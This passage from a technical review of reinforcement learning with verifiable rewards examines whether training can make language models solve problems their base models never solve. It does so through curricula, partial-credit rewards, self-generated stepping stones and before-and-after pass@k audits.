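With partial credit, the same unmodified model reached 92.2% on the AIME problem. A larger model judged the solutions and gave credit for five steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. An answer of 118, the most obvious near miss, earned 0.6, and the correct answer, 117, earned 1. Designing this reward required knowing the solution and the most likely mistake. However, the model never saw the list of steps, and some of its correct solutions took a different route from the one Clay and colleagues used for planting. They trained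 and tested the model on this one problem, so the experiment does not show whether the model became better at others.

The suppressed version ended at 0% even with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earns 0.6 if it contains all five steps but the wrong final answer, or if it answers 118. The model may therefore have learned nearly the whole derivation and missed only the final answer, which its earlier fine-tuning had taught it to avoid.

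On the film quotation, the reward based on edit distance raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B's only from 0.31% to 7.0%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviours with vanishing support in the base model. Their evidence supports this only when the base model already produces the behaviour, even if rarely. The models that improved most under a dense reward started with about one success in 200 and one in 25, and every model that started at zero stayed there under both kinds of reward.

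### Easier versions of an unsolved task

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, chose a task that their model never solved. The prompt lists the links of a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a centre, and the model must give the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct path.

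They tried four training methods on these graphs:

- Dr. GRPO, a close relative of GRPO, uses only the pass/fail mark of the whole answer.
- VinePPO gives credit to each step of an answer according to how much that step raises the model's chance of finishing correctly.
- Progress Rewards does much the same, but a different policy, called the prover, finishes the answer.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one correct answer among several, which encourages variety.

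All four methods ended with a success rate of zero on the large graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh gave the two methods with step-by-step credit about five times as much training time, and their success rate was still zero. Because they had written several of the implementations, they also ran all four methods on smaller graphs, with three branches of three nodes, to check that the code worked. The model solved about 20% of these at the start, and every method learned the task.

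Changing the method had failed, but changing the training data worked. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs as well.

Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten branches. With five branches of two nodes, it could find the answer by looking up a single link, so it never learned to go back from a dead end and try another branch. In both runs the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. The five-by-five graphs helped because they require the same procedure as the large ones, which is to follow a branch to its end, go back, and try the next.

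Researchers often can't tell in advance which easier problems will help. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore mixed problems of all four sizes in equal parts, including the two sizes that had not helped, and the model learned to solve every size. At least on this task, the unhelpful problems did no harm when mixed with useful ones.

In one side experiment, a model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. The proof of support preservation does not cover this kind of transfer between prompts.

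The outside help was a generator that could produce graphs of any size and check every answer, and few real tasks have such a generator. The study also tested only one small model on one task, and the method still requires some success on the easier problems.

### Partial scores and a sudden rise

Another way to train a model from zero success is to score incomplete solutions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of programming problems called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In the HAS puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours and reject all others.

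Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If we treat all 12,800 attempts alike, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This score rose for about 100 steps, then levelled off, but almost no program passed every test.

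The second stage started from this partly trained model and used the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then the rate rose suddenly to almost 100%, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. An engineer who had stopped the second stage after 400 steps would probably have concluded that it did not work.

Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of training with little visible progress. In their account, it is the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But the same curve can come from steady improvement. Suppose a prompt has a small success rate $p$ and the trainer samples groups of $G$ answers. A group contains a success with probability of about $Gp$, and such a group produces an update of size $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, by the formula for GRPO given earlier. The average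 update is therefore proportional to $p$. An update of a given size also multiplies a small probability by a roughly fixed factor, so it adds an amount that is itself proportional to $p$. Together, these two effects give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant, and the time needed to double the success rate is $1/(2cp)$. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about as long as all the later growth together, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. Real training is more complicated, because many prompts share the same parameters, but a long plateau does not mean that the model is learning nothing.

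The model also produced some correct programs during the plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 programs each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 programs. Even if only one in 10,000 had been correct, the model would have had about 35 to learn from. The warm-up probably worked by raising the success rate from almost zero to a level where correct programs would appear in this many attempts.

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau. Adding earlier successful programs back into the training data made the rise start earlier, but the model then took longer to converge. They also tried a method close to self-correction, in which they inserted feedback, such as the failed test cases, after an answer and let the model continue writing. This also made the rise start earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong program even after explicit feedback.

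The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. A curriculum of easier puzzles gave mixed results on HAS. After training on basic puzzles, one model trained on a family about matching colour patterns and then mastered HAS. Another trained on a family that treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, and it made little progress on HAS. The two families were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching resembles HAS. As with the graphs, the easier problems helped only when they required a procedure similar to that of the target task.

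The outside help in the warm-up was the test cases. Each one specifies the correct verdict for one tape, so whoever writes the test has to know what the program should do but not how to write the program. The test cases contain much less information than the solution steps in the AIME experiment, and software projects often have such tests already.

### Why partial credit gives conflicting results

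Prakash and Buvanesh found that dense rewards could not get training started from zero, while Sun and colleagues found that they could. Most of the conflict disappears once we look at how each method computes partial credit. VinePPO gives step $i$ of an answer the credit

$$A_i = V(y_1 \ldots y_i) - V(y_1 \ldots y_{i-1}),$$

where $V$ is the share of successful answers when the model continues from that point several times. If every continuation fails, both values of $V$ are zero and so is the credit for every step. The method can divide the credit for a success among its steps, but it has nothing to divide when there is no success. Progress Rewards has the same problem in its usual form, because the prover is the starting model with the best of four continuations.

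Test cases and edit distances compare an answer with something outside the model, so they can rank one failure above another even if the model has never succeeded.

| Source of partial credit | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own continuations | Ten-branch graphs | 0% | 0% |
| Continuations by stronger models | Ten-branch graphs | 0% | 0% |
| Edit distance to the target | Film quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 48.8% |
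| Edit distance to the target | Film quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Known steps of the solution | AIME problem | 3.92% | 92.2% |
| Known steps of the solution | AIME problem, answer suppressed | 0% | 0% |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | HAS puzzles | 0% | 100% |
| Share of tests passed | PREPEND puzzles | 0% | 0% |

Only the HAS puzzles went from no observed successes to reliable ones, so an external partial score doesn't guarantee success either. For example, Prakash and Buvanesh replaced the prover with two stronger models that had learned from the easier graphs and could solve 65% and 85% of the large ones. Early in training, these provers gave non-zero credit to about 50% and 60% of the steps, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the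 model being trained. A step that helps a capable prover finish the task may be useless to a weaker model that can't continue from there.

A partial score can also reward answers that bring the model no closer to a full solution. A program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct, but writing a fully correct program might still require starting from scratch. A useful partial score has to distinguish between the failures the model actually produces, and give higher scores to answers from which the model can reach a full solution through small changes.

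A self-correction pipeline with unit tests could use this kind of credit by keeping revisions that pass more tests than the original answer, even if they still fail some. Scoring revisions by how often the same model can continue them to a correct answer would not help while every continuation fails.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

Prakash and Buvanesh needed a generator to produce easier graphs, but a language model can write easier problems itself. A model that can't solve a hard calculus question may still be able to write useful exercises on the chain rule. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student. They collected competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and set half of them aside for testing. Training directly on the other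 half helped only marginally.

In SOAR, the teacher writes 64 questions with answers, and the student trains on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward is the resulting change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard training problems. The teacher never sees those problems, so the reward is its only information about them. After each round, the student normally returns to its earlier state, but if the recent gains are large enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

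On the unseen hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the self-written questions raised pass@1 fourfold and pass@32 twofold. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, they raised pass@1 twofold and pass@32 1.5-fold. The starting rates were very low, so the model may still have been unable to solve most of the problems. Pass@32 can only double from a value above zero, so even before this training the model could occasionally solve some of the problems it had failed 128 times.

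The teacher's questions were useful even when most of its own answers to them were wrong. Having questions that made sense and were suitably difficult mattered more than having correct answers. Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress on real problems also worked better than using rewards that ignored those problems. Those other rewards tended to make training unstable or the questions repetitive. SOAR therefore depends on known answers to the hard training problems, although neither the teacher nor the student needs a worked solution.

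Self-written problems vary greatly in quality. *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied them without training the solver. A model writes an easier problem, called a stepping stone. The solver works it out, then attempts the original problem with that solution in its prompt. Across three sets of competition problems, the best of 20 stepping stones raised accuracy by 13% on average. The best of 20 random competition-style questions brought no improvement, so the relation to the original problem matters.

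However, choosing the best stepping stone required the correct answer to the original problem, and the benefit was much smaller without that choice. On the hardest set, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 69.8% alone and 72.8% with a stepping stone of its own, slightly below the 73.2% it scored with the revision method Self-Refine. Stepping stones written by the smaller model Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by only 0.6% on average. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write better ones, the gain was 3.1%, but the training examples came from GPT-OSS-120B and were scored using known answers. The solvers in these experiments also started well above zero.

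*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces STONE, a method for choosing easier problems as stepping stones without an answer key. It starts with problems to which a model gives inconsistent answers. For each one, the model writes up to three easier problems, attempts each of these eight times, and keeps at most two on which at least six attempts agree. A second copy of the model, given the worked solutions to these easier problems, then assigns probabilities to each token of an attempt at the original problem. Training moves the first copy, which is given only the original problem, towards those probabilities.

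Agreement was a useful filter. A stronger model judged 78% of the selected stepping stones to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those the filter rejected. The selected stepping stones were about as good when the model's most common answer to the original problem was wrong. So a model can be reliable on easier problems related to one it can't solve reliably.

With short reasoning, STONE raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.6% to 66.3%. An earlier method that showed the second copy the correct solution gained only 8.5 points. But the untrained model scored 76.1% when it could reason at length, so STONE's gain probably came largely from abilities the model already had. With long reasoning, STONE added only 3.1 points. Chen and colleagues reported the best saved version of the model for each benchmark, as their comparison studies had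 done. Selecting that version required an answer key, although training did not, and may slightly inflate the scores.

STONE selects problems on which the model's answers disagree, rather than problems the model never solves. The model can still be right half the time on a selected problem, and STONE leaves out problems on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The study is good evidence that a model can improve by working on easier problems without labels, but it does not test starting from zero success.

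In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test but gave the model more outside help. They took 98 mathematics problems that GPT-OSS-120B had failed in all eight attempts, excluding failures where it had run out of space. For each problem, they gave the model one simpler problem with a verified solution that did not reveal the solution to the original. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy was 46.9%.

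Eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. The model would surely have solved some of the 78 problems with a few more attempts. But more attempts alone can't explain an average of 46.9%, so the simpler problems did help. Stronger models wrote those simpler problems after solving the hard ones. The experiment shows how close the model was to a solution, but not that it could have come up with the simpler problems itself.

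Lu and colleagues' full method uses the same idea to produce training problems. Stronger models break a hard problem into simpler ones, write new variants of the parts, and combine the variants into new problems. The method keeps those that the target model solves in some attempts but not all, so that each provides a learning signal. Training on them raised GPT-OSS-120B from 61.2% to 69.8% on eight benchmarks. In a controlled comparison, the method reached 69.2%, compared with 65.3% for training on the original problems and 63.9% for training on variants written directly by a stronger model. The direct variants often changed only the surface of a problem. Again, easier problems helped only if they preserved the reasoning that the hard problem required.

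The study also shows that fewer problems go unsolved when the model can write longer answers. On a set from which Lu and colleagues had removed most of the easy problems, GPT-OSS-120B failed every attempt at 33.1% of the problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but at 10.6% with a limit of 64,000. For about two thirds of the problems that had seemed impossible, the model evidently needed more tokens rather than more training.

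### What pretraining has to supply

Easier problems can help only if the model can already do something useful with them. It is hard to tell what pretraining has taught an ordinary model, because the training data are so large and varied. Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore pretrained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). They controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem required and its setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

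Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range improved pass@128 on both ranges, by up to 42%, so the model learned to solve problems it had almost never solved before, without training on them. The improvement disappeared when the training problems were too familiar or too hard. They recommend training on problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves in many, and reselecting these problems as the model improves.

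This fits the theory, since such problems give the model successes to learn from. But selection alone can't help if the model solves none of the available problems. It works when the problems form a chain in which learning each level makes the next one solvable.

Another experiment varied how much pretraining the model had on a topic. Pretraining covered one topic thoroughly, with problems of up to 20 operations. A second topic appeared only in two-operation problems, and Zhang and colleagues varied how common these were. Reinforcement learning then used both topics equally, with problems of every length.

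When the second topic was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. The reinforcement learning data included short problems on the second topic in every case, so the model failed because it lacked enough earlier exposure to solve some of them, not because there were no easier problems to learn from.

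The minimum exposure was only 1% of the data, but that is still 100 million tokens out of 10 billion. The threshold also comes from models with 100 million parameters trained on artificial problems, and may be different for a large model that knows many related topics. The more general result is that the earlier examples could be very simple. Nobody showed the model a long solution on the second topic, but it combined short operations from that topic with what it had learned about long problems elsewhere.

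Some of the model's long solutions had a different structure from those it had seen on the first topic, so it was not just reusing old solutions with the nouns changed. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with composed functions, in which models trained with reinforcement learning could handle combinations that the base model had failed on. In all these cases, the components came from the researchers or the pretraining data, and an automatic check determined the reward.

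Sun and colleagues found similar results in another part of DELTA, where a program has to calculate the path of a bouncing ball. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six separate skills, such as handling gravity, a moving box or several balls. After training, the model solved 60–70% of the problems in some combinations it had not practised, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easy to combine in programming because a programmer can often merge the code for each.

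As problems demanded the same skills at greater difficulty, the model's success rate fell from 70–85% at the training level to 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at the one after that, and below 10% at the hardest. The model solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. These problems require an idea that was not part of the separate skills or their combinations.

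## Before-and-after sampling of models trained on their own answers

The experiments that start from zero mostly use small models and purpose-built tasks. For larger reasoning models, researchers can often obtain the weights from before and after reinforcement learning. They sample both models many times on the same problems and compare which problems each one ever solves. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never does, training on its own answers has taken it beyond what it could already produce. Most of these models learned from first answers rather than revised ones, but as in the last two steps of a self-correction pipeline, a check selects answers and training makes the selected ones more likely.

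### Gains, losses and chance

Some problems are solved by both models and some by neither. A problem that only the trained model solves is a gain, and one that only the base model solves is a loss. With $k$ samples per problem from each model, the difference in pass@k is

$$\text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{base}} = \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{\text{problems}}.$$

A model can improve greatly on single attempts and still become unable to solve some problems it sometimes solved before. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one sample per problem, the trained model solves 60 problems and the base model solves 2 on average. With 256 samples per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 60.

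Chance alone also produces gains and losses. If a model solves each of 1,000 problems once in 256 tries on average, a batch of 256 samples per problem will leave about 367 unsolved. A second batch from the same model will solve about 232 of those 367 and fail on about 232 that the first batch solved. A researcher who followed only the 367 failures would report 232 new abilities in an unchanged model. A fair audit therefore compares gains with losses, or draws fresh samples from the base model on the problems it failed.

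A model that gets a problem wrong on one attempt can get it right when sampled repeatedly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right after training. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

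The same bias can make a training method look better than it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems on which the base model and an ordinary trained model both failed all 16 attempts, while a third model solved each at least once. The third model's accuracy on these problems fell from 9.4% in the original samples to 3.6% with 256 samples. Its developers had picked the problems because the model had succeeded on them, so they did not count them as evidence that it could solve a wider range of problems.

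### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, which has university-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. They found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

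Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

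| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on single attempts came in the first 150 steps, and most of the fall in pass@256 came later. On the easier benchmark MATH500, models trained with six different algorithms all had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what the trained models can do, but a trained model could solve fewer problems overall and still solve some that the base model can't. As further evidence, they report that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

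*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) questions whether the curves reliably cross. It counts a crossing only if the trained model is significantly ahead of its base model at some small $k$ and significantly behind at some larger one. Of nine public models, including four that researchers had cited as primary evidence for a ceiling, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models. This doesn't show that the base models fail to catch up, since a benchmark with few problems may be too small to establish a crossing.

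Length limits also affect the comparison. Base models tend to write longer and less disciplined answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, which can create a crossing or hide one. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its answers and got every one wrong. This excludes gains that come from finishing within the limit, but eight failures are too few to show that the base model could not solve the problem.

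### Counts from eight trained models

Wu and colleagues classified every problem for eight trained models, with up to 16,384 samples per problem on some tasks. They used 256 samples for OLMo-2-1B. The first six rows cover mathematics and other subjects, and the last two cover only mathematics.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
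| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. If training had no effect, each problem whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Chance could easily produce the splits in the last three rows, but is unlikely to explain those in the first five.

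The losses are small compared with the improvement on single attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on single attempts and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle types, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

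Other papers report a more even balance, or more gains than losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports average gains of 5.4% and losses of 6.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks, with 256 samples per problem. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write program specifications that a computer can test. With 256 samples on each of 300 problems, reinforcement learning brought 33 gains and 1 loss, a split that chance can't plausibly explain. But the base model, which had already been fine-tuned on this task, narrowed the gap from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 samples. With more samples, it might also have solved some of the 33 problems.

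### Right answers for wrong reasons

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a large $k$ gives it more chances to do so. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If one response in ten ends in a random guess, the chance that at least one guess is right is about 2.5% with 256 samples and 56% with 8,192.

Base models probably get more answers right by luck, because their final answers are more varied and so more likely to include the right one. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and found that training concentrated them on fewer alternatives in every comparison. Some of the recorded losses may therefore reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost ability.

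Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school maths set GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore explains few of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. Their programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

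Reading solutions by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct, as judged by another language model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) finds that the average difference between this measure and ordinary pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models. The measure therefore adds almost nothing to pass@k on the newer models, and it works only if the judge actually assesses the reasoning. Lucky answers are still a problem on hard tests, however. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) flags correct answers to AIME 2025 problems where the chance of success jumped only late in the response, a sign of guessing, and finds that these answers can greatly inflate pass@k.

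### The claim that longer training helps

In 2025, Liu and colleagues developed ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning that includes the reference resets described earlier and other measures that keep the model's answers varied. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises their claim that a model can learn through prolonged training to solve some problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling.

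The counts by Wu and colleagues support a limited version of this. The second ProRL model gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, which fits another finding by Liu and colleagues that gains are largest where the base model is weak. But the same model lost 175 problems. ProRL can help a model solve some new problems while it loses others, and the usual average shows only the net loss. Four people, including ProRL's lead author, worked on both papers, so the two results don't come from rival groups.

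ProRL's base model had also learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. ProRL's gains therefore show what reinforcement learning can add to a model that has already had such training, rather than to one that has learned only from ordinary text.

Coverage can also grow for a while and then stop. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Wu and colleagues tracked a smaller run in which the balance of gains and losses worsened over time. On the OlympiadBench competition problems, gains fell from 13 after 30 steps to 5 after 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61.

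### Too much training on solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

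Their argument starts from how much pass@k grows when a problem's success rate $p$ rises slightly:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one eighth. If a trainer samples eight answers and one is correct, the model can almost certainly already solve that problem within 256 tries. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the model's most likely solutions and can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

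Yuan and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, so each update only pushed the model away from those answers. Coverage, measured by pass@256, still rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it.

However, a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries still has a 93% chance of failing eight times in a row. The improvement may have come largely from rare solutions becoming more common.

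Their practical method, which concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. Standard REINFORCE lost 8.5 points on Minerva and 9.8 on OlympiadBench. The largest improvement, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30, and each result comes from one training run. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can avoid a net loss in pass@256 than that it can produce large gains.

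Yuan and colleagues also followed 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During standard training, the model solved 70 of them at least once at epoch 2 and 38 at epoch 20. The researchers calculated the probability that all of a problem's successes would fall in the later batch by chance if its success rate had not changed, instead of drawing a second batch from the base model. That probability is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Only 27 of the 70 problems had two or more successes, and only 3 had five or more.

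This is weak evidence of new abilities. At least 61 problems counted as solvable for the base model because of a single success in 256 attempts, so many problems were close to the limit of detection. A second batch from the base model would probably have solved many of the 265 as well. Across several hundred problems, even a few cases with five successes could arise by chance.

Yuan and colleagues point out that 68 of the problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which a single lucky sample can't explain. But an unlucky first batch can produce this pattern. If the base model solved a problem 1% of the time and happened to fail all 256 first attempts, nearly every later batch would contain a success even if training had no effect.

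The losses are better established. By epoch 20, the model no longer solved 152 problems that the base model had solved, 32 of them at least five times.

### Which problems are lost

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026), Zhou proposed that the losses fall mainly on boundary problems, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but often enough to have a reasonable chance within 256 tries. Groups of eight answers to such a problem often contain no correct one. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the shared parameters and makes the model more certain of its usual answers. The rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough.

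Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to the base model on any problem that the base model failed in all eight samples, and to train normally on the rest. Zhou reports that pass@256 was 73.0% with this method, 68.3% with ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model, and that the success rate on single attempts also improved.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, and both figures can't be right if they describe the same set. The base model's scores, and three new training runs' average scores on competition problems, also match to the decimal those that Yue and colleagues had already published. The explanation is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

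The data from Yuan and colleagues offer some independent support. Of their 152 losses, 120 were problems that the base model had solved in fewer than five of 256 attempts, although chance accounts for some of these. Zhou's remedy keeps the model from changing on problems with no successes, while Yuan and colleagues train on them most. Both differ from ordinary training, in which a group of failures supplies no signal and the model drifts.

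*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent training runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same rarely solved problems. Between two different base models, the correlation in gains was only 0.25. Whether training helps with a problem seems to depend on what the base model can already partly do, rather than on how hard the problem is in general.

### Success that multiplies across steps

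A model can start solving problems that were previously out of reach by improving on skills it already has. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that if a solution needs $M$ steps and the model gets each right independently with probability $s$, the whole solution succeeds with probability $s^M$. For five steps at 30% each, that is 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the whole solution succeeds 17% of the time, a 69-fold increase.

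One study used four invented systems of algebra, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine and another on knitting instructions, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%.

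Resampling can't explain this result. If a problem's true success rate were 2.3%, the highest rate compatible with 128 failures at 95% confidence, another 128 samples would contain about three successes, and 16 or more would be extremely unlikely. Wang and colleagues required a large jump, which avoided the ambiguity of problems that go from zero successes to one. No one showed the models a solved chain, so this is good evidence that training on easy parts can make whole solutions appear. It agrees with the results on combined skills in DELTA.

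Whether this counts as going beyond the base model depends on how many samples are drawn from it. At a success rate of 0.24%, 128 samples have a 27% chance of containing a correct answer, and about 1,230 samples have a 95% chance. Wang and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable before training, while someone who drew several thousand samples would say that the base model could already solve it. They would still agree about what training did. Saying that the base model could already solve the problem is less useful for longer chains. With 20 steps that each succeed 30% of the time, the success rate is about 1 in 29 billion, which is too low for any audit to find the solution in the base model.

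The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models kept most of what they could do before. As with the benchmark results, the average success rate rose even though some abilities declined.

### Looking inside the model

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the model's internal processing of a problem might hardly change. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in this processing across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on school maths problems. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity.

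The probes performed about equally well at every checkpoint. For one type of mistake, their scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but could barely do so during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model gives answers more than how it reasons.

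Their sampling results don't settle whether the base model already had the solutions. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of 128. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and they never sampled the model from before then. The probes also measure only whether information about a planted mistake is present, and a model could learn to combine steps more reliably without changing that measure.

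### Solutions to open problems

In benchmark studies, a trained model might have seen a similar solution in its training data. This is much less likely with unsolved problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Nobody could have shown the model a worked solution to an unsolved problem, so a demonstration of the particular solution is not always necessary, even for very hard problems.

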